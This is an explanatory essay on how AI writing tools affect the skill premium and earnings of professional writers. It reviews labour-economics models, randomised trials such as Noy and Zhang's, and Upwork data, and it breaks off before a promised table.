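# Do AI writing tools reduce the skill premium of professional writers, and who bears the cost of cheaper prose?

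## What a skilled writer is paid for, and how cheaper prose could change it

Professional writers are paid to write everything from product descriptions and advertising copy to news reports, speeches and novels. Some earn far more than others, partly because they write better. Economists use the term "skill premium" for the extra pay a skilled worker earns over a less skilled one for comparable work. Large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have disrupted this premium. They learn statistical patterns from vast collections of text and use them to write new text on request. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone with an internet connection has been able to get a competent letter or brochure in seconds for almost no money.

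Cheaper prose doesn't necessarily reduce the premium skilled writers earn, and they may not be the ones who end up poorer. Some beginners may lose work because clients who used to hire them now hire nobody, while others who could never have sold an article may now sell several. Working out which of these happens, and to whom, requires defining a few terms and doing a little arithmetic.

### Volume, pay and premium

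People arguing about AI and writers often confuse three quantities. The volume of work is the amount of writing that clients commission, counted in jobs, contracts or hours. The rate of pay is what a writer receives for a unit of it, such as a word, an hour or an article. The skill premium is how much more an expert earns than a novice for the same work, measured as a percentage or in dollars. If a novice earns $100 for an article and an expert earns $160 for the same assignment, the premium is 60 percent, or $60.

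A strong reputation can also bring a writer more work. On a freelance marketplace, a writer with excellent reviews may charge the same hourly rate as one with middling reviews and win three times as many contracts. This advantage is a demand premium, and it can grow or shrink without any change in hourly rates.

Pay can fall without a matching fall in the amount of work. Economists measure an occupation's exposure to AI as the share of its tasks that a language model could speed up greatly. *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) compared US jobs at the tenth and ninetieth percentiles of exposure. Wages in the more exposed jobs fell by 4.9 percent relative to the less exposed ones, with no detectable change in employment. In separate data on job adverts and employment histories, the relative decline was 8.7 percent for advertised pay and 10.8 percent for starting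 pay. Writers are a tiny part of that labour market, so these figures are not a reliable estimate of the effect on them.

### Four ways AI can move them

Levelling happens when a tool improves weaker writers' work more than stronger writers' work, narrowing the gap in quality. Controlled experiments, starting with one by the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, have mostly found that weaker writers gain most. Levelling lowers the skill premium, but it can do so without anyone losing a job or income.

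Substitution happens when a client uses AI instead of hiring a writer. Writers get fewer jobs, and the effect on the skill premium depends on which jobs disappear. If clients stop buying $30 product descriptions but keep buying $3,000 speeches, average pay per job rises while writers' total income falls. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) uses company spending records to track how much each of thousands of firms spends on online freelance marketplaces and on AI providers, and estimates the rate at which AI spending replaces freelance spending.

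AI also brings in new writers, because people with shaky grammar, or with English as a third language, can now offer work that clients will accept. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, describe the effect on wages as a race between productivity and scarcity. Making each worker more productive pushes pay up, while letting more people do the job pushes it down.

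AI can make a good writer more productive. A copywriter who finishes a brochure in half the time earns twice as much an hour if the price of a brochure holds and clients want twice as many. Both are big assumptions, and a client who knows that the work now takes half as long may well offer half the price.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up to keep the sums easy. Suppose clients pay $20 for each point of quality in an article. A novice writes at 5 points and an expert at 8. Then both start using AI, which lifts the novice to 7 and the expert to 8.5. Finally, clients discover that the same AI will produce a 6.5-point article for free, and from then on they pay writers only for quality above that level.

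| | Novice earns | Expert earns | Premium as a ratio | Premium in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $100 | $160 | 60% | $60 |
| Both writers use AI | $140 | $170 | 21% | $30 |
| Client can get 6.5 points free | $10 | $40 | 300% | $30 |

The middle row shows pure levelling, where AI sharply reduces the skill premium without making either writer worse off. The ratio drops by almost two thirds, while the novice earns 40 percent more than before and the expert 6 percent more.

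In the bottom row the ratio rises to 300 percent, even though the novice's fee has fallen 90 percent from the start and the expert's 75 percent. The dollar gap between them is the same as in the row above, and the ratio rises only because the novice's fee is now so small. A researcher who measured only the ratio would wrongly conclude that AI had greatly increased the reward for skill.

Both writers lose $130 between the middle row and the bottom one, which is the price of the 6.5 points that the client no longer buys. If a point of quality is worth $20 to the client, the client gains $130 on each article. Economists call this gain consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they did pay.

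Writing faster would make up only part of the expert's loss. If AI halves the time an article takes, the expert can write two in the hours one used to take, but would earn $80 for those hours instead of $160, and only if clients commission twice as many articles. The novice, earning $10 or $20 for the same hours, would probably find other work and drop out of the statistics, leaving no novice pay to compare with the expert's and so no premium to measure.

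These results depend heavily on the quality of the free draft. If it were worth only 4 points, the two writers would earn $60 and $90, a premium of 50 percent, and their loss would be much smaller. If it were worth 7, the novice would earn nothing. The example also leaves out the time the client spends writing instructions and checking the result, and it assumes that clients can tell a 7 from an 8.5 before they pay, which many can't.

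### Which tasks the machine takes

The example treats writing as a single task, but most writing jobs combine several, such as research, interviews, drafting, fact-checking and reassuring clients. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) asked what happens to pay when machines take over some of a job's tasks and leave the rest. David Autor is a labour economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Neil Thompson directs a research lab there.

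Their model ranks tasks from 0 to 1 by the expertise they demand. A worker with expertise *e* can do every task up to *e* but none above it. An occupation combines generic tasks that anybody can do with expert tasks, the hardest of which ranks φ, and each worker must be able to do every task that machines don't. Automation moves up the ranking from the bottom, and *I* is the highest level it has reached. A worker therefore qualifies for an occupation if either the worker's expertise or the level of automation is at least as high as the hardest task (max(*e*, *I*) ≥ φ).

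In another example with invented numbers, a copy-editor's hardest task has a difficulty of 0.5 and a speechwriter's 0.8. While machines can handle tasks only up to 0.3, both workers gain, because software does their routine work, each produces more, and the hard tasks still keep newcomers out. Once machines reach 0.5, the copy-editor has no expert task left. Anyone can now do the job, so more people enter and the wage drops in a single step to what unskilled work pays. The speechwriter's pay keeps rising until machines reach 0.8.

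So automating an occupation's easy tasks raises its wages and reduces its employment relative to other jobs, because fewer people qualify for the remaining tasks. Automating its expert tasks lowers its relative wages and raises its relative employment. In the model, automation always increases total output but always leaves somebody worse off.

To test this, Autor and Thompson compared official descriptions of the tasks in 303 US occupations in 1977 and 2018. They scored each task's expertise by how rare and specialized the words in its description were, then compared changes in expertise with changes in wages and employment from 1980 to 2018. A rise of one standard deviation in an occupation's expertise was associated with wages about 18 percent higher, and a rise of 0.1 standard deviations with a fall of about 5 percent in employment. Their main example is two office jobs that computers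 transformed at the same time. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving. Their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their real hourly pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17. Inventory clerks lost pricing and tracking and kept counting and stocking. Their number rose from 0.54 million to 1.48 million, while their real hourly pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

In lecture slides with the same title, Autor and Thompson (2026) chart proofreaders and taxi drivers, two occupations more relevant to writers, against all other US occupations.

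| Change from 1980 to 2018 | Employment | Hourly wage |
|---|---|---|
| Proofreaders | −60% | +44% |
| Taxi drivers and chauffeurs | +249% | +16% |
| All other occupations | +49% | +20% |

Proofreaders lost their simplest tasks, such as laying a proof beside the original copy on a reading board. They kept or gained harder ones, such as checking text against the rules of grammar and composition. The job was once a matter of catching misspellings, Autor remarked in a talk that Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Real Impact of Automation on Jobs* (2025) reports, and has become one of helping people write. For taxi drivers it was the expert part that went. Satellite navigation replaced years of learning the streets, and Uber let almost anyone with a car take passengers. (The Stanford article dates the 249 percent from 2000. On the chart it runs from 1980, and the rise since 2000 works out at about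 150 percent.)

The taxi case is weaker evidence of falling wages than people tend to suggest. In MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*, Thompson sums it up as lower wages and many more drivers. But the slides show drivers' pay up 16 percent since 1980, compared with 20 percent for everyone else, while the number of drivers surged. The proofreaders' figures may also reflect publishers needing fewer proofreaders once software caught the typos. Autor and Thompson concede the same possibility for accounting clerks, since their model assumes that demand keeps growing as a service gets cheaper. Across all 303 occupations, changes in expertise alone explain only about 4 percent of the variation in wage growth. The pattern holds on average, but it would be rash to use it to forecast wages in any single trade.

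Their data stop in 2018. Language models now do well at grammar and helping people write, the tasks that protected proofreaders then, so the next round of automation could reverse the outcome for them. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) expect a similar reversal in Amazon's warehouses, where software first removed the need for judgement and robots may now remove the lifting, leaving fewer, more technical jobs. They also note that proofreading is an easy task for a professor but an expert one for an editorial assistant, so an AI that proofreads saves the professor time but makes the assistant's skill less valuable. Drafting is similar. An investigative reporter does the difficult work before writing up the story, whereas a client who buys product descriptions is paying mostly for the drafting.

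The model assumes that any two workers who qualify for an occupation produce exactly the same amount in it, so it has no skill premium between a good copywriter and a mediocre one. It applies to writers only if each tier of writing counts as a separate occupation. When average pay in an occupation falls, the wage data don't show whether employers are paying experienced workers less or lower-paid beginners have joined and lowered the average. Autor and Thompson tried to separate the two causes, but their estimates were too imprecise.

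### When clients stop telling writers apart

Levelling narrows the gap in quality between writers. Clients may then treat writers as interchangeable and choose among them by price, which is called commoditization. In the theory set out by Fukui and colleagues (2026), employers come to see workers with different levels of skill and experience as closer substitutes when AI reduces the differences in what they produce.

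In the invented example, the expert's article was 3 points better before AI, which was worth $60 to the client. The novice had to undercut the expert by more than $60 to win the job. Once AI narrows the gap to 1.5 points, a $31 discount is enough. If the client can't notice a 1.5-point difference, any discount is enough, and the expert has to match the novice's price or lose the work. The premium can therefore fall much further than the quality gap, even if nobody's writing gets worse and the total amount of work stays the same. Economists have looked for this effect in hiring records from Upwork, a large freelance marketplace.

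### Who bears the cost

Incidence is the term for who ends up bearing a cost, whoever appears to pay it first. For example, a government can tax employers, who can pass the tax on to their staff by holding wages down. *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (Fan, 2025) applies the idea to automation and AI in the United States. It maps 306 occupations by their cognitive, manual and interpersonal skills. In its model, workers replace one another less easily the further apart their occupations are on the map. A worker who can move easily to a neighbouring occupation escapes some of the loss. Copywriting's neighbours are editing, marketing and translation, and language models are also used in all three.

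When prose gets cheaper, the cost could fall on quite different people:

- Strong writers, if levelling or commoditization wears away what clients will pay for the difference.
- Beginners, if AI takes the simple jobs on which they used to learn, although easier entry works in their favour.
- Clients, who mostly gain from lower prices but may spend more time checking drafts and sorting through applicants who all sound equally good.
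- Readers, if cheap text crowds out the good text or just makes it harder to find.
- Authors who sell straight to the public, through dilution: new titles spread readers' spending over more books, so that each book earns less. No client ever decides to pay these authors less.
- People who don't write for a living but used good writing to prove something else. A careful cover letter worked as a signal, something costly that a worker does and an employer reads as evidence of ability. Once anyone can produce one in seconds, able applicants lose a way to stand out and employers lose a way to find them.

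Unions and courts can shift part of the cost again, to studios or AI companies. The gains won't necessarily reach the people who lose out. Autor and Thompson note that new kinds of expertise usually benefit different workers from those whose expertise has become obsolete.

### Separating AI from everything else

Freelance writers' incomes can fall for reasons unrelated to AI, so a simple before-and-after comparison is weak evidence of AI's effect. Researchers usually address this with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a less affected group over the same period. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a platform listed 1,000 writing jobs a month before ChatGPT and 700 a year later, while its photography jobs fell from 1,000 to 900. Writing jobs fell by 30 percent and photography jobs by 10 percent, so the estimated effect of AI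 is the difference, 20 percentage points. This estimate is valid only if writing and photography jobs would have followed the same path without ChatGPT. Researchers usually check that the two groups moved together in earlier years, but that can't prove they would have continued to do so. The estimate will also be too small if displaced writers take up photography and drive down fees there, because AI will then have hurt the comparison group too.

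In practice, the most awkward problem is timing. According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*, Iscenko and Millet (2026) found that job postings fell more in AI-exposed occupations, but that the fall began in 2022, before ChatGPT was available to the public. They think rising interest rates fit the dates better. If companies cut writing-heavy jobs more than others when borrowing gets expensive, a difference-in-differences study can attribute to AI a decline that higher interest rates caused.

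### What a word paid before ChatGPT

Journalism has an unusually long record of what freelance writers earn. In 2020 the Freelance Solidarity Project, a division of the US National Writers Union, opened a Rate Sharing Database and asked freelance media workers to enter as many of their pay rates as possible. *Freelance journalism rates have barely changed since 2000* (Novak and byers, 2026) draws on a year spent reviewing the entries and describes decades of stagnation. The database is a rough measure because its entries come from people who chose to submit them. US consumer prices rose by about 82 percent between 2000 and 2024, so a fee that stayed at $1 a word lost some 45 percent of its buying power.

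Freelance journalists told Digiday, which covers the media business, that they typically earn $0.50 to $1 a word and that the rate hadn't moved while prices rose 22 percent between January 2020 and January 2024. One of them, Kate Morgan, who has written for The New York Times, had earned the same rates since she started in 2015. The Nation, a US magazine, agreed to lower minimum rates with the Freelance Solidarity Project, at $0.25 a word online and $0.40 in print.

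British figures are no better. In a non-representative 2024 survey of almost 500 journalists, cited by the Reuters Institute, those whose main occupation was freelancing had a median income of £17,500, below the minimum wage. One freelancer told the institute that rates seemed the same as a decade ago, and that twenty-odd years of experience made no difference to them. In a survey of 401 UK freelance journalists by Sheffield Hallam University and the group Freelancing for Journalists, 85 percent had seen offers of 20p a word or less and 55 percent reported a best rate of at least 50p, so at least 40 percent must have seen both. Because the same writer can face rates that differ by a factor of 2.5 or more depending on the buyer, a spread in rates is poor evidence of a skill premium.

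Inflation makes it harder to blame AI for the fall in writers' real pay. A freelance journalist's fee that stayed the same from January 2020 to January 2024 lost about 18 percent of its value to inflation, and ChatGPT was available for only the last fourteen months of that period.

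## The Noy and Zhang experiment and the trials that followed it

Pay records mix the effect of AI with the effects of inflation and interest rates. A randomised trial avoids this problem because researchers assign the tool at random. *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, 2023) reports the trial of AI writing that later studies often cite. The trial ran in January and February 2023, about two months after ChatGPT came out, and *Science* published the results that July.

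Noy and Zhang recruited 453 college-educated professionals through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. On average, they had spent about ten years in their occupation and earned about $70,000 a year. More than 40 percent were managers, only about a quarter were marketers or grant writers, and the rest were consultants, data analysts and human resources staff. So most of them were not professional writers, though they wrote as part of their jobs.

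Each participant did two tasks of 20 to 30 minutes from their own occupation, such as a press release, a short report or a delicate email. Between the tasks, a random half registered for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and got some guidance on using it. The other half registered for Overleaf, a document editor, so that both groups had to sign up for something. Hardly any of that half went on to use it. Everyone earned $10 plus a bonus of up to $14 for quality. Three experienced people from the same occupation graded each piece from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used ChatGPT.

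On the second task, the control group took 27 minutes on average and the ChatGPT group took 17. Noy and Zhang report that ChatGPT reduced the time by 40 percent and raised quality by 18 percent (the average grades were 3.80 and 4.53). Both figures are probably too low as estimates of the effect of using ChatGPT, since a fifth of the people who were offered it didn't use it and 10 to 20 percent of the control group did. People with a low grade on the first task gained one or two points, while the quality of work from people with a high grade didn't change. Both groups saved about ten minutes.

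### How they measured levelling

If skill carries over from one task to the next, a good first grade should predict a good second one. In the control group, people who scored a point higher on the first task scored 0.41 points higher on the second, on average, compared with 0.14 points in the ChatGPT group. Two people three points apart on the first task would therefore be about 1.2 points apart on the second without ChatGPT, and 0.4 with it.

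The gap between stronger and weaker writers shrinks from the first task to the second even without ChatGPT, because grading is noisy. Two graders' marks for the same piece had a correlation of only 0.44, and someone who got a lucky first grade is unlikely to be lucky twice. ChatGPT's levelling effect is therefore only the extra shrinkage in the group that used it, which was about two thirds of the gap that would otherwise have lasted. In a draft that Noy and Zhang released in March 2023, with 444 participants and a slightly different calculation, ChatGPT erased about half of that gap, as the correlation between first and second grades was 0.49 without it and 0.25 with it.

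Grades became more equal mostly because people handed in text written by the same model. A third of the ChatGPT group said they had submitted its first answer unedited (68 percent in the March draft of the paper). Another 53 percent said they had edited it, but they were active for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting it in, and most of their changes were trivial, such as filling in a placeholder. People who spent longer editing didn't get better grades. Noy and Zhang also gave the graders raw ChatGPT output, and it scored as well as the participants' versions.

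That last result matters most for pay, because a client who could type the prompt did not need the participant. It puts these tasks closer to the row of the earlier invented example where the client gets 6.5 points free than to the row where both writers use AI and both earn more.

Noy and Zhang tested whether ChatGPT mostly helps people with good ideas and clumsy prose. In the March draft, people whose writing was weak compared with their other skills gained no more than anyone else.

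### From grades to pay

The experiment measured output, but it also included a small pay scheme in which some participants earned $1 for each grade point. For the two people who started three points apart, the gap in their second bonus would be about $1.24 without ChatGPT and $0.43 with it. The skill premium falls by two thirds and nobody earns less. That result depends on the price per point, which Noy and Zhang fixed in advance but real clients can lower.

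What happens next depends on demand and on who can do the remaining work. Noy and Zhang thought that demand for software could expand massively if it got cheaper, but were less sure about advertising. They also asked whether a company would end up with one senior advertising manager directing ChatGPT, or ten juniors writing prompts and fixing the results. In Hosseini and Lichtinger's terms, whether productivity or scarcity affects pay more depends on the answer.

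The tasks also suited ChatGPT because they were short, could be described in a self-contained prompt, and required no knowledge of a particular client and hardly any factual accuracy. In a survey two weeks later, about a third of the participants not using ChatGPT said it was no use in their job, mostly because it lacked information about their customers or products. Clients presumably pay experienced copywriters partly for that knowledge. The graders came from the right occupations, but they weren't clients and lost nothing if they misjudged a press release.

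In *Large Language Model in Creative Work*, Chen and Chan asked experts and non-experts to write advertising copy, ran the ads on social media and counted the clicks. Non-experts who wrote their own copy and used the AI for feedback improved, and their ads came to resemble the experts' ads. Letting the AI do most of the writing brought no significant benefit, and it hurt the experts, who stuck too closely to its draft. So the gap between strong and weak writers can also narrow because the strong ones get worse, in which case clients who pay for the best writers get weaker copy.

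The trials disagree about whether AI makes writers' work more alike, which is the condition for commoditization. MediaPost reported on an experiment in which Doshi and Hauser asked 293 non-professional writers for an eight-sentence story. Ideas from AI helped the less creative writers most and made the stories more similar to one another. But Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, did not find that essays by 211 undergraduates became more alike.

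### Levelling with stronger models

GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, so the 2023 result could be too. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) came closest to repeating the experiment with a better model, in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* In late 2025 they gave 1,174 adults in Argentina an email from an imaginary boss about a struggling business, such as a cafeteria, with a report attached. Participants had to write back with a diagnosis and a solution. A random half had an assistant running on GPT-4.1. Two thirds of the score was for content and one third for the writing.

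Without AI, people who had completed more than half of a university or college course outscored the less educated by 0.548 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the better-educated group did better than about 71 percent of the other group. With AI, the gap was 0.139 standard deviations, about a quarter as large, and both groups did much better. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) also reports levelling outside experiments, in the cover letters that freelancers send to clients.

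Cruces and colleagues grouped people by education rather than writing skill, and few if any were professional writers. Their results are therefore better evidence about who can now do an office writing task than about how AI affects the gap between good and mediocre copywriters. Another model, GPT-5-mini, graded the answers, but two economics students who graded a tenth of them by hand gave similar scores.

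Some trials have found that AI widens the gap between strong and weak workers. Benzell and Myers (2025), in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, list ten studies of generative AI at work. The gap narrowed in seven of them, including those on advertising copy, professional writing and legal work, and widened in those on investment analysis, entrepreneurship and debating. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the evidence, finds that weaker users gain most when a task is well defined, and stronger users gain more as it becomes complex and open-ended.

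Benzell and Myers have a different explanation, in which a tool can narrow the gap between workers and then widen it as it improves. In their model a job consists of two tasks, and in one version a worker's output is the square root of the product of their two skills. Workers use AI for a task only when it is better at it than they are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weak writer scores 4 at both drafting and judgement (knowing what is worth saying), that a strong writer scores 9 at both, and that AI can only draft.

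| AI's drafting skill | Weak writer's output | Strong writer's output | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4 | 9 | 5 | 2.25 |
| 9 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 16 | 8 | 12 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 36 | 12 | 18 | 6 | 1.5 |

At first only the weak writer uses the tool, and the gap shrinks. Once AI drafts better than both of them, they differ only in judgement, and every further improvement in drafting makes judgement more valuable. The gap ends up wider than it was before AI, although the ratio never goes back up. If AI then becomes better than the strong writer at judgement too, the two produce exactly the same thing. (It works differently if the stronger worker happens to be the worse drafter. That worker adopts the tool first, and the gap widens from the start.)

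There is a little evidence that AI can improve drafting without improving judgement. *Harnessing GPT for Enhanced Academic Writing* describes a three-day trial in which early-career social scientists worked on papers with or without GPT-4. The tool improved clarity and coherence but not originality, methodological rigour or depth of analysis. The trial had only 22 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

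The model's weak point is its assumption that workers know when the AI is better than they are. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers one of 13 AI models, or none, and had experienced peers grade the results from 0 to 7. On tasks such as writing an analytical report, people without AI averaged 3.52. The models' unedited output improved steadily as the models became more powerful, and the best models averaged above 6. People working with a model averaged about 4.35, however good the model was, because they improved weak models' drafts and made strong models' drafts worse. Merali paid a $15 bonus for any grade of 5 or more, so people with the best models were, on average, turning drafts that qualified for the bonus into ones that didn't.

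In 2023, people added almost nothing to the model's drafts on these short tasks, and with stronger models they seem to have made the drafts worse. A client with such a task and a good model would do better without a writer. In that case the model replaces the writer, and no skill premium remains. But the tasks took 20 to 60 minutes and the participants were not professional editors, and a good editor may know when to leave a draft alone.

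Skill at using AI could earn a premium of its own. In a trial reported in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026), participants taught themselves a technical subject with or without AI. Neither their grades nor what they already knew predicted how much AI helped them. People who were good at questioning the model and at filtering and checking its answers gained the most, while people who were bad at this gained little or did worse. The trial didn't test writing, and the people with this skill may not be today's best-paid writers.

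### AI prose against expert writers

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared AI with trained literary writers, whose craft demands far more skill than press releases and office emails. They recruited 28 writers from leading US Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing. The writers and three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 famous authors, including Margaret Atwood, Salman Rushdie and Han Kang. Readers compared a human passage with an AI one without knowing which was which. The readers were the MFA writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated members of the public.

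When the models worked from instructions and a few examples, the MFA readers strongly preferred the human passages. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports the same kind of contest, in which they preferred the human passages 82.7 percent of the time. The general readers already thought the AI passages were better written.

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o, or trained it further, on each author's complete works. Now even the MFA readers preferred the AI. Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate that MFA readers would choose its passage 58 percent of the time for quality and 74 percent for likeness to the author, and that general readers would do so 70 and 80 percent of the time. Software that had detected 97 percent of the earlier AI passages detected 3 percent of these. In interviews afterwards, Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that some of the expert writers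 had lost confidence in their own judgment of good writing.

Fine-tuning a model on one author and generating 100,000 words of raw text cost $81 in the median case. That is about 0.3 percent of what the MFA writers would charge for a manuscript of that length, which implies a fee of roughly $27,000. The comparison leaves out the considerable work of turning raw text into a coherent novel, and nobody has shown that the model's lead over 450 words would last for 300 pages. The MFA writers were also at a disadvantage because they were imitating someone else's style, whereas Atwood earns her living writing in her own. The fine-tuned model's skill came from the authors' books, and those authors receive none of the $81.

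For the skill premium, the general readers' disagreements may matter more than their preferences, because readers who can't agree on which passage is better are unlikely to pay extra for it. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement, the general readers scored 0.08 on quality before fine-tuning and 0.12 after it. The MFA readers scored 0.41 before and 0.67 after.

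Larger, less controlled tests have produced results similar to those from the general readers. The New York Times published a quiz that set passages by authors such as Cormac McCarthy and Ursula K. Le Guin against versions by Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model. More than 86,000 people took it and 54 percent preferred the AI passages, according to SmarterX. The vote on the excerpt from McCarthy's *Blood Meridian* was a tie. *Problems with AI prose* explains that Claude received each human passage and wrote its own version, so the scene came from the original author. In *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, Read declined to treat the quiz as a turning point, because other tests had already shown that non-experts modestly prefer AI output. In one such study, described in an article from the University of Virginia, non-expert readers found AI poems more moving and more meaningful than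 the work of famous poets.

### Practising with AI

A skill premium also depends on what writers can do without the tool, and on whether beginners learn to do it. Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Coach not crutch*, ran three experiments on this, with their predictions and methods registered in advance. Participants read a short lesson on five principles of professional writing, such as "less is more", and most then practised on a badly written cover letter. Finally, participants rewrote another badly written cover letter without AI and with copy and paste switched off.

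In the experiment with 2,238 people, some practised with an AI tool that instantly rewrote the letter according to the five principles, some practised alone and some didn't practise. The AI group typed about a quarter as much as the people who practised alone, yet their unaided letters were 0.38 standard deviations better. The advantage was just as large the next day, when people who had practised alone did no better than people who hadn't practised at all. Lira and colleagues had described the design to 150 outsiders, and almost two thirds ranked practising alone above practising with AI.

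The experiment with 2,997 people compared the AI tool with Google searches and with personal feedback from 49 professional editors, who averaged 25 years of experience. People who had practised with AI scored 0.20 standard deviations above those who had worked with the editors' feedback, and 0.46 above the Google group. Another group was asked how much of a dollar they would spend on feedback, and offered 38 cents for an experienced editor and 28 cents for the AI. Most of the difference came from their belief that the editor would help more, so it could disappear once buyers learn otherwise.

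In the remaining experiment, with 2,003 people, those who only looked at a letter the AI had rewritten improved as much as those who practised with the tool. This suggests that practising with AI works because people learn from the example.

These results are less impressive than they first look. GPT-4o scored the letters on the same five principles that the AI tool applied, so people who practised with the tool were to some extent preparing for the test. Scores from human raters and from a rival model matched GPT-4o's fairly well. But when people chose which applicant they would interview, without knowing how anyone had practised, the AI group in the first experiment won 54 percent of its comparisons, against 50 percent for those who practised alone. The AI group and the editors' group tied. Cover letters are also formulaic, and a single good example may teach much less about writing a feature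 article. Weak writers learned no more than strong ones, so practice raised skill without narrowing the gap between them.

Contractor and Reyes followed their undergraduates for longer. The students had 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. A random half could use AI. A week later everyone wrote another essay without AI, and those who had been allowed it before scored 0.24 standard deviations higher. According to chat records, most users had asked ChatGPT to explain things. The 9 percent who mainly had it write for them handed in better essays on the day, but the advantage was gone a week later. These were fewer than ten people who had chosen to use it that way, so they may already have been less keen to learn.

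Cruces and colleagues found something similar when they took the assistant away and asked participants to explain the cause of the business problem. The less educated people who had used AI did slightly better than those who hadn't, but they trailed the better-educated AI users by 0.20 standard deviations. People who relied heavily on AI did well on the original task whether or not they made an effort, but they did well afterwards only if they had made one.

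The results are more worrying for people learning a trade. Contractor and Reyes cite a trial by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which programmers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar set of tools did substantially worse on a later test without it. They also cite Autor and colleagues (2026), who studied patent lawyers with an AI drafting assistant. When the lawyers later worked without it, the senior ones had improved but the junior ones hadn't. If the same is true of writers, AI could bring beginners' work closer to that of experts while widening the difference in their skills without it.

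## Freelance writers' earnings on Upwork in the months after ChatGPT

AI narrowed the gap between weak and strong writers' work in the trials, where researchers decided what that work was worth. On a freelance marketplace, clients make that judgment and can also choose to hire nobody. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, tracked writers on Upwork from before ChatGPT's release until April 2023. Drafts of the paper circulated from August 2023, and *Organization Science* published it in November 2024.

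Clients on Upwork post job descriptions, and freelancers apply or accept invitations. Most jobs are short, remote and self-contained. A client who finds ChatGPT good enough can stop hiring the same week, whereas a company with a staff writer has a contract to honour and other tasks for the writer. So if AI reduced the work available to writers, the loss should appear early on Upwork.

### The comparison

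In April 2023 Hui and colleagues downloaded the profile and work history of every freelancer that Upwork's search would show them. They kept the roughly 85 percent who worked in a single occupation and dropped anyone whose first job paid far more or less than the average of their first five, because freelancers sometimes fake a job to pad their record. That left 79,322 people, whose work they tracked by month from January 2022.

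The affected group was writers, proofreaders and copy-editors. Google searches pairing "GPT" with "writing" were far more common than searches pairing it with any other Upwork field. The comparison group was freelancers in all other fields except designers and artists, who faced competition from image generators.

Most of these freelancers got work through Upwork only occasionally. On average, they started a job in 18 percent of months, listed a rate of $28 an hour and earned $181 a month on the platform.

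A difference-in-differences analysis used each freelancer's own earlier months as the baseline. Writers and the comparison group followed similar trends through 2022. After ChatGPT came out, the writers fell behind, and the gap was still growing when the data ended.

### How large the fall was

Relative to other freelancers, writers' monthly jobs fell by 2 percent and their monthly earnings by 5.2 percent. The August 2023 draft by Hui, Reshef and Zhou has the same two figures, from a sample of about 92,500 people. Writers were 1.2 percentage points less likely to start any job in a given month, and those who did start one took on 4.7 percent fewer jobs than before.

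The 2 percent figure doesn't fit the other numbers if it means what it appears to mean. Hui and colleagues describe the 1.2-point decline as a drop of roughly 10 percent in the chance of getting work, though it is nearer 7 percent when measured against the whole sample's average of 18 percent. If 7 to 10 percent fewer writers had work in a given month, and those who had it did 4.7 percent fewer jobs, the total number of jobs fell by about 11 to 14 percent.

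The mismatch arises because the study converted its monthly figures with the inverse hyperbolic sine. Percentage changes don't work when most months contain no jobs, and this formula behaves like a logarithm for large numbers but accepts zeros. For someone who does 50 jobs a month, a change of 0.02 on that scale is a change of 2 percent, but for someone who does one job or none, it can't be read as a percentage. In an appendix, the study also uses a Poisson model, a standard method for counts whose results do convert into percentages, and finds a 14 percent fall in jobs. It doesn't specify whether the model removes month-to-month changes that affected everybody, so 14 percent may be too high. But a double-digit fall is easier to reconcile with the 21 percent relative drop in job posts for writing and coding that *Who Is AI Replacing?* reports.

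The earnings figure has the same problem. By the same calculation, writers' earnings fell by 12 to 15 percent, or $22 to $27 a month for the average freelancer in the sample, not $9.

The fall in earnings is less certain than the fall in jobs. The main estimates adjust for each freelancer's ratings, past income and number of past jobs. Without those adjustments, the estimated fall in earnings shrinks from 5.2 to 3.5 percent and is no longer statistically significant. The estimated fall in jobs shrinks from 2 to 1.5 percent but remains significant. Matching writers with other freelancers who had similar records gives a larger fall in earnings, 7.4 percent.

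### Whether skill protected anyone

Upwork doesn't grade freelancers' writing, so Hui and colleagues inferred each writer's skill from six measures. Three were the freelancer's number of past jobs, total past earnings and the average skill level of those jobs, all measured just before ChatGPT's release. (Clients mark each job as entry, intermediate or expert, which the researchers scored as 1, 2 and 3.) The other three, which clients see on a profile, were a Top Rated badge from Upwork, a success rate based on past clients' reports, and the hourly rate the freelancer asks for. For each measure, they tested whether writers who scored higher lost less work after ChatGPT's release than writers who scored lower.

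The stronger writers' estimated losses were larger in every comparison, though the difference could often be due to chance. In the table, "clear" means that chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 5 percent of the time, and "borderline" means 5 to 10 percent of the time.

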